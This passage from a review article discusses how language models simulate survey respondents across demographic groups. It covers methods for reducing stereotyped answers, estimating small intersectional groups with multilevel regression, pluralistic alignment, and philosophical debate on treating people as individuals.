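When the researchers made four of these persona types answer more consistently, the excess correlations returned. Not every model gives inconsistent answers, however. Most of Gemma's personas changed sides less often than people did, and GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled answers were at least as consistent as human ones.

### Stable differences between personas

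Bang and colleagues' alternative, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each persona lasting reasons to differ from other members of its party. It follows Converse's finding that people who pay little attention to politics tend to form their opinions issue by issue. The method has five steps:

1. Start with a demographic and political profile, then randomly assign high, medium or low political engagement, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%.
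2. Randomly decide whether each of six values, such as tradition or security, is very, somewhat or not very important to the persona.
3. For each subject in the survey, state whether the persona is more liberal, more conservative or about the same as most people who share its politics. Highly engaged personas have no such deviations, while those with low engagement deviate on about four subjects in five.
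4. Ask the questions and sharpen the resulting probabilities so that the persona answers consistently. With the setting used, a 60–40 split becomes about 94–6.
5. Adjust the answers until the totals for each question match a real survey, either overall or within each party. This adjustment keeps the personas in order, so one that leaned towards higher answers than another still does.

Matching the totals within each party automatically corrects the average gap between parties, so the real test is whether opinions go together in the simulation as they do in the real data. To measure this, the researchers took the difference between the simulated and real correlation for every pair of questions, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. The table compares the methods at 90% of human reliability.

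| Survey and model | New method | Best alternative | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 questions, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| 14 questions, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| GSS, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The first row covers 91 pairs of questions, and its figures correspond to a typical error per correlation of 0.17 for the new method, 0.23 for the best alternative and 0.12 between two human samples. The new method therefore removes about half of the best alternative's error above the human level. The advantage is least certain in the last row, where the new method did best in only 76% of repeated comparisons. Its settings also made Gemma's personas too consistent. On the 14-question survey, the personas changed sides in 0.4% of cases.

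Most of the improvement came from the stated deviations on particular subjects. Replacing all the added traits with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error on the 14-question survey from 1.68 to 2.10, so longer prompts alone don't explain the result. Yet shifting Qwen's original probabilities numerically, without describing any deviations in the prompt, worked almost as well, with an error of 1.74 at the reliability used in the table. With Gemma the error was 2.46, so the written descriptions mattered for that model.

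However, the deviations are random draws, so they give a party a realistic amount of disagreement without showing which of its members disagree. For instance, a researcher can't use them to learn whether older Democrats differ from younger ones on taxes.

The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, which doesn't provide the probabilities needed for sharpening. When the researchers matched only the overall totals, the method had an error of 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. When they matched the totals within each party, the reminder that people hold mixed views did better, with an error of 1.91 compared with the method's 2.22. GPT-6.1 Sol had applied each persona's deviation from its party too uniformly. For example, a persona that was more conservative than its party on climate policy was more conservative on every climate question.

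The method also depends heavily on American party politics. It describes deviations as liberal or conservative, and all three surveys are American and political. Users must name every subject in advance, because deviations on some subjects did not reduce the excess correlations on others. They need real totals for the questions they want to simulate, so the full method can't replace a survey that nobody has carried out. The method does not stop personas from overreacting to news either. In the federal spending survey, it lowered the average effect of a news item on Qwen's personas from 0.64 to 0.39 standard deviations, but the effect on real people was 0.10.

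### Training on survey answers

Further training can help with questions and groups for which no survey results exist. Suh and colleagues trained four base models, none newer than Llama 3, on how 22 groups answered Pew questions. They then tested the models on other Pew surveys and on the GSS, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the distance from real answers, averaged across the four models.

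| | Other Pew surveys | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| An even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt for each model | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
| After training | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Two samples of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Some of the prompted models were barely better than an even split. Training improved all four models, even on groups missing from the training data. For example, the training data included no age groups, but the distance for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115 in Llama 2 7B.

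A model could achieve this by learning only how Americans answer in general. Suh and colleagues tested for that by comparing the predictions for one group with the real answers of another. Among real people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained model, unlike the untrained one, reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two education groups.

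More data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data produced about three quarters of the improvement. The researchers estimated that a dataset 25 times as large would reduce Mistral 7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the distance between two human samples.

The training also covers one question at a time, so it doesn't teach the model which opinions go together. OpinionGPT, which was trained on groups' own writing instead of survey answers, had the same weakness. Training on preferences between replies may not solve it either. Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt in which such training only partly reduced excess correlations among simulated philosophers.

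Recent work has used smaller models. Skobelev and colleagues found that a few thousand survey answers were enough to bring the variety of a model's answers close to the human level. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to improve accuracy only for the groups that a model represented worst. They compared 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States with World Values Survey data. For Bielik 11B, a Polish model, the five least accurate personas were all American. They trained it on 1,180 examples from those five groups, which took 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The examples covered politics, economics and family life but not religion, which was the subject of the test question.

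The error for the five groups fell by 16.8%, but errors increased elsewhere. After training, the five least accurate personas were all older Chinese people. The training examples also contained only each group's most common answer to a question, whereas Suh and colleagues used the whole distribution. Training on a single answer per group could make flattening worse even as the average error falls.

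### What a careful test needs

A test needs a separate human floor for each group, because samples from small groups differ more by chance. In Suh and colleagues' data, the floor was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who hadn't finished high school. A simulation with a distance of 0.05 would be nearly perfect for people who hadn't finished high school, but for the older group that distance would be about four times the floor.

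Repeating the questions shows whether the differences among personas are stable, but exact repetition may be too easy a test. When Bang and colleagues reworded the 14 questions, the reliability of their Qwen personas fell from 95% to 83% of the human level. Other methods reached 32% to 44% with their chosen settings.

Tests of a remedy should check the spread of answers within groups separately. In Kang and colleagues' test of how partisans rate the parties, GPT-4o used life stories and notes from simulated experts. Its gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 points were closer to the real 1.6 than most of the base models' were. But the gaps were about 3.7 standard deviations, versus 2.2 among real people, so the spread of GPT-4o's answers must have been only about half the human spread.

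Combined groups also need separate tests. Telling a model to consider both identities didn't prevent collapse, and Suh and colleagues leave combinations of identities an open question. A remedy could improve a model's answers for Republicans and for Black people, yet the model could still ignore one identity when simulating Black Republicans. Researchers can detect this by comparing the model's answers for the combined group with both the additive prediction and real respondents' answers.

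A remedy must be tested on data that weren't used to build it. Bang and colleagues used half of each survey to calculate the totals and the other half to test the method, but both halves came from the same survey at the same time. They therefore repeated the GSS test with totals from 2022 and answers from 2024. At 90% of human reliability, the new method's error rose from 1.11 to 1.17 for Qwen and from 0.95 to 1.05 for Gemma, but the method still did better than the alternatives. A stricter test would use a survey conducted after the model's training ended, so that the model couldn't have seen the published results.

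## How a system should represent a person who belongs to several groups

A researcher who wants to know what Black Republicans think of a policy needs an estimate for the group. An assistant talking to one Black Republican has to respond to her as an individual, because even a good group estimate doesn't settle what she thinks. A good reply to her also reveals little about the group's views.

An invented case illustrates both tasks. Suppose 50% of Americans support a policy, including 80% of Black people and 30% of Republicans. Support is 30 points above average among Black people and 20 points below average among Republicans, so the additive prediction for Black Republicans is 60%. A survey includes 30 Black Republicans, and 12 of them (40%) support the policy.

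### Estimating the views of a small group

The survey figure of 40% comes from so few people that its standard error is about 9 points. The additive prediction uses far more data but leaves out anything specific to the combination of groups. Political scientists usually combine the two kinds of evidence with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) traces to a 1997 article by Gelman and Little.

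Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, explain the regression step with test scores from several schools. A researcher could estimate each school's average only from its own pupils, but the results would be erratic for small schools. Giving every school the overall average would avoid that problem but would assume that all schools are the same. A multilevel model uses a compromise called partial pooling. It estimates from the data how much schools differ, then pulls each school's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for schools with few pupils.

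For Black Republicans, the model pulls the survey figure towards the additive prediction. (A regression on the whole survey would also allow for the small overlap between the two groups, which simple addition ignores. Suppose it gives 60% too.) The weight on the group's own data is V / (V + W / n), as in MAIHDA, and

estimate = weight × group's own figure + (1 − weight) × additive prediction.

If interactions typically have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their variance V is 0.05², or 0.0025. For a yes-or-no question with 40% support, the variance W among individuals is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and dividing by the 30 respondents gives 0.008. The weight is therefore 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.008), or about 0.24, and the estimate is 55%.

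The next table shows how the result depends on the number of respondents and the typical size of interactions, assuming 40% of respondents support the policy.

| Black Republicans surveyed | Typical interaction | Weight on their answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 0 | 60% |
| 30 | 5 points | 0.24 | 55% |
| 30 | 10 points | 0.56 | 49% |
| 300 | 5 points | 0.76 | 45% |

The model estimates the typical size of an interaction from all the combinations in the survey. But a combination this unusual may have a larger interaction than most, and the model would then pull its estimate too far toward the additive prediction. The 55% estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 47% to 64% even if the additive prediction were exact.

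Poststratification corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people. Suppose 20 of the 30 respondents are college graduates, but only a third of all Black Republicans are. Ten of the graduates support the policy (50%), as do two of the other ten respondents (20%). Weighting these figures by the group's real composition gives an estimate of 30% support, instead of the sample's 40%. In practice, the model would first pull both figures towards its predictions, because each comes from so few people.

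*Bounding MrP* (2026) notes that this step requires the full joint distribution of the characteristics, which means a count for every combination. Separate totals for Black people, Republicans and graduates aren't enough. The US census doesn't ask about party, so a researcher would need another source for these counts. The method also assumes that, within each combination, people who took the survey resemble those who didn't.

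The number of combinations grows quickly. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) describes an application with 64 demographic categories in each of 50 states, which makes 3,200 cells. Some cells have one respondent or none. According to *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019), researchers who don't use partial pooling usually merge empty cells or ignore interactions altogether. A multilevel model can include interactions without treating every chance pattern in a small sample as real, but including all of them can still make the estimates unstable.

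Rennard and Xypolopoulos argue that simulated respondents should be compared with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Their finding that the effects of separate identities nearly add up in real groups supports this, because MRP works best when separate identities account for most of the differences. They also warn that correcting a model's neglect of race by making it emphasise race more would bring back caricature unless the correction used real data. Language models have an advantage over MRP when a question is one no survey has included, because MRP needs at least some people's answers.

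Whichever method produces the estimate, the output should be a distribution. If 55% of Black Republicans support a policy, a system that answers "as a typical Black Republican" and supports it every time leaves out the 45% who don't. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows that a small overall error can hide a serious omission. In its example, a group divides 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model omits an answer that one person in ten gives.

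They also suggest checking whether a group label helps at all:

improvement = distance from the group without the label − distance with the label.

Suppose the true figure for Black Republicans is 55%, and a model gives 50% by default and 80% when the prompt names the group. The label moves the answer in the right direction, but the error grows from 5 points to 25, an improvement of −20 points. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because these show whether a model invents differences.

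### From the group to one person

Now suppose an assistant is talking to one Black Republican and has only the additive prediction of 60%. She mentions that she once signed a petition against a similar policy. If opponents are six times as likely as supporters to have signed it, Bayes' rule divides the odds of support by six:

odds of support = (0.60 / 0.40) / 6 = 0.25.

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of 20%. Starting from the better estimate of 55% would give 17%, so one informative remark matters much more than the choice between the two group figures. Even a system that considered only her race and started from 80% would end up at 40%.

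The factor of six has to hold among people like her. If the petition circulated mainly at Republican meetings, her signature might mostly show that she is a Republican, which the 60% already reflects.

Language models can't be relied on to make this adjustment, because they made too little use of people's own answers in the profile-swapping experiment by Wang, Shan and Ku. Developers who want an assistant to put a user's own statements first therefore need to test whether it does.

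### Ignoring groups or reflecting them

The simplest policy is to ignore group membership. The assistant would start from the national figure of 50%, and the petition would lower it to 14%, close to the better group estimate of 17%. This policy makes sense for a coding question, where the user's race doesn't affect the answer.

But treating all groups alike can also be unfair. If nine users in ten want one kind of answer and the tenth needs another, an assistant that always gives the most popular answer will fail the same people every time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that post-training usually fits models to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They cite evidence that many models lean towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives, so an assistant that ignores the user's identity may still favour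 those perspectives.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

- A model with Overton pluralism presents all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
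- A model with steerable pluralism follows a perspective that someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does.

Distributional pluralism suits a simulated survey better than an assistant, because the assistant would have to answer at random. Sorensen and colleagues also note that such a model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that it is unclear whose opinions a general chatbot should match.

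Steerable pluralism is useful when the user asks for a particular perspective. But if that perspective is defined only by a broad group label, the model may stereotype the group. Sorensen and colleagues say it may be necessary to evaluate combinations of attributes. For the woman in the example, Overton pluralism is the safest choice while her view is unknown, because the assistant can set out the main positions without guessing which is hers. Its weakness is false balance, where a model presents a poorly supported position as reasonable.

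Researchers disagree about whether adapting to one user counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies this as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate problem, because predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their view is consistent with the distinction between estimating a group's opinions and responding to one of its members.

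In a review of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and the real people whose views defined success. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of opinions within a demographic group. This gap is notable because a caricature leaves out that range.

### Treating people as individuals

Critics of stereotyping often object that it fails to treat people as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) examines what this could mean, using the example of a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Staff at Dewey's lunch counter had refused to serve anyone who looked queer because the managers regarded young queer customers as troublemakers. Activists replied that the staff should judge people by their behavior.

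Beeghly argues that the objection is too strict if it means that nobody should ever judge a person by group membership. A lost five-year-old who approaches someone in a shop uniform, expecting help, is judging that person by group membership and does nothing wrong.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more permissive definition in 2011. We treat people as individuals if we take account of all relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view the assistant may start from 55%, but it must also take the petition into account.

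Critics think this definition misses what is special about people. Beeghly points out that it would apply equally well to a cup, since someone can fail to use all the available information about a cup without wronging it. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on respect for autonomy instead, and says that it doesn't rule out generalising. In the later version that Beeghly discusses, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and must not disparage her capacity to choose. It could be acceptable to expect a woman at a party to pick up a baby because many women like babies, but not because biology supposedly leaves her no choice.

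Models tend to keep party and drop race. The fact that the woman in the example chose her party and not her race doesn't justify this. Few Black people join the Republicans, so joining may have meant something different to her than to a White member. An assistant that ignored her race would understand her choice less well.

Beeghly's main counterexample is a man on a bus who passes the Dewey's protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He knows nothing about them as individuals and can't get off to learn more, so he can satisfy both definitions even though his judgment plainly wrongs them. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and only with help from a deeper principle such as respect.

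Unlike the man on the bus, an assistant can usually ask users about themselves, so Lippert-Rasmussen's definition requires more of it than of a passing stranger. But taken too literally, the definition could encourage a company to collect everything it can about its users. The word "reasonably" therefore has to cover privacy as well as effort.

A system can also fail by not treating someone as a member of a group. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen distinguish groups that can act, such as organisations, from social categories that can't, such as race and gender. A woman who writes a letter on behalf of her local party branch is acting as a member of it, and an assistant that treated the letter as her private opinion would misunderstand her. Her membership is irrelevant if she asks about her own taxes.

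### When an accurate inference can still wrong someone

Some philosophers argue that even a well-supported inference can wrong the person it is about. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu describes a guest at a conference dinner whom another diner mistakes for a waiter. Even if most people in the restaurant who look like the guest work there, the guest could reasonably resent the guess. Basu argues that we care what others believe about us as well as how they act. *The wrongs of racist beliefs* adds that evidence may support a racist belief because racism has shaped the world the evidence comes from.

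The traditional view, called evidentialism, is that only evidence determines what a person should believe. Defenders of moral encroachment hold that moral considerations also affect whether a belief is justified, and Basu (2021) sets out what they would have to show.

Renée Bolinger makes a related argument about racial generalisations that depends on the difference between assigning a probability to something and accepting it as true. Accepting it requires better grounds when a mistake would do serious harm. An assistant can apply this distinction by using 55%, or even 80%, as a probability without writing "supports the policy" in its memory of the user. If it wrote that, it would treat the claim as a fact in later conversations.

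*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* defends the opposite view, that a belief by itself wrongs nobody, though the actions and attitudes that accompany it may well wrong someone. The dispute matters less for assistants than for people, because sending a reply or storing a label is an action on either view. We also don't need to decide whether language models have beliefs.

Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that in a society where race is correlated with occupation, people either ignore relevant base rates (the statistical frequencies in a group) and lose accuracy, or use them and absorb associations that lead to insults. One of Gendler's examples is the Black historian John Hope Franklin, whom a woman at a Washington club took for an attendant.

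In the invented example, a system that guesses a Black person's view of the policy from race alone would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For Black Republicans, the best guess from race and party together would be right only 55% of the time. When a person's groups tend to hold opposing views, group statistics are a poor guide to what that person thinks, so leaving them out loses little accuracy. Leaving out group information can do much more harm in medicine, where ignoring a patient's age or sex could mean missing a disease.

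### Speaking for other people

Wang and colleagues compare simulating group members to earlier cases of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. Many autistic people want inclusion and less stigma, but carers and relatives who spoke on their behalf often argued for medical treatment instead. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who don't deal with the world as blind people do. Wang and colleagues argue that people's own experience gives them an authority that a simulation lacks, and that this concern would remain even if models became accurate.

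Wang and colleagues consider replacing people with a language model most objectionable when only a member of the group can answer from experience. They think it can be acceptable to use a model to label a dataset when labelling by hand would be too expensive, or to collect ideas that supplement what real people say.

A demographic prompt can essentialise identity, which means presenting it as a fixed and innate cause of how people think. For example, a persona that starts every answer with "As a Black woman" implies that her identity causes the opinions that follow. This makes differences between groups seem larger and more permanent than they are. A survey table also uses group labels, but it can show disagreement within each group without implying a cause.

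The historical argument is strongest when a simulation replaces people who would otherwise have been consulted. A simulated pilot study followed by real interviews excludes nobody. Small groups are expensive to reach, so researchers have the strongest incentive to simulate them instead. In the example, surveying another 270 Black Republicans could move the estimate from 55% to 45%, but simulating a thousand of them would provide no new evidence about what they think.

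### Letting people decide which identity matters

Another approach is to let users say which of their identities, if any, an assistant should consider. This respects how they see themselves and suits people whose identities matter differently on different subjects. The woman in the example may want her religion to affect advice about a funeral but not about a mortgage.

Choosing an identity doesn't prevent caricature, however. If she tells the assistant that being Black matters to her question, the model may respond with a stereotype of Black people, and if she names two identities, it may still ignore one. She may also mention her party because she disagrees with it, so her choice doesn't reveal her opinion. It is often better to let users state a goal or value directly, as in the example of priority for people with limited mobility, because the model doesn't have to work out what a group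 label implies. People also shouldn't have to disclose their race or religion to get a good answer.

The table compares what each position would recommend for the Black Republican in the example, before and after she mentions the petition.

| Position | Before she mentions the petition | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore group membership | Reply as to anyone else, starting from 50% | Lower the estimate to 14% |
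| Reflect group distributions | Report that about 55% of Black Republicans support the policy | Report the same figure, as a fact about the group |
| Treat her as an individual | Use 55% tentatively, or ask | Lower the estimate to 17% and respond to her reasons |
| Avoid inferences that could wrong her | Attribute no opinion to her, and ask if it matters | Respond to what she said, not to her race |
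| Let her choose | Ask whether she wants either identity considered | Follow her choice and her own words |

The positions differ most before the user has said anything relevant. Once she has, they all lead to nearly the same reply, except the one concerned with group distributions, which applies to questions about the group, and she may not have asked one. An assistant can therefore settle much of the disagreement by asking her a short question, as OpenAI's guidance already recommends in its recipe example.

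Asking people about themselves doesn't help when the system has reason to doubt the answer. In ChatGPT's age prediction, for example, some minors would claim to be adults. Using statistical signals to estimate age protects some of these minors but also restricts some adults by mistake. Whether the system treats those adults as individuals then depends on whether they can correct the mistake and how much they have to reveal to do so.
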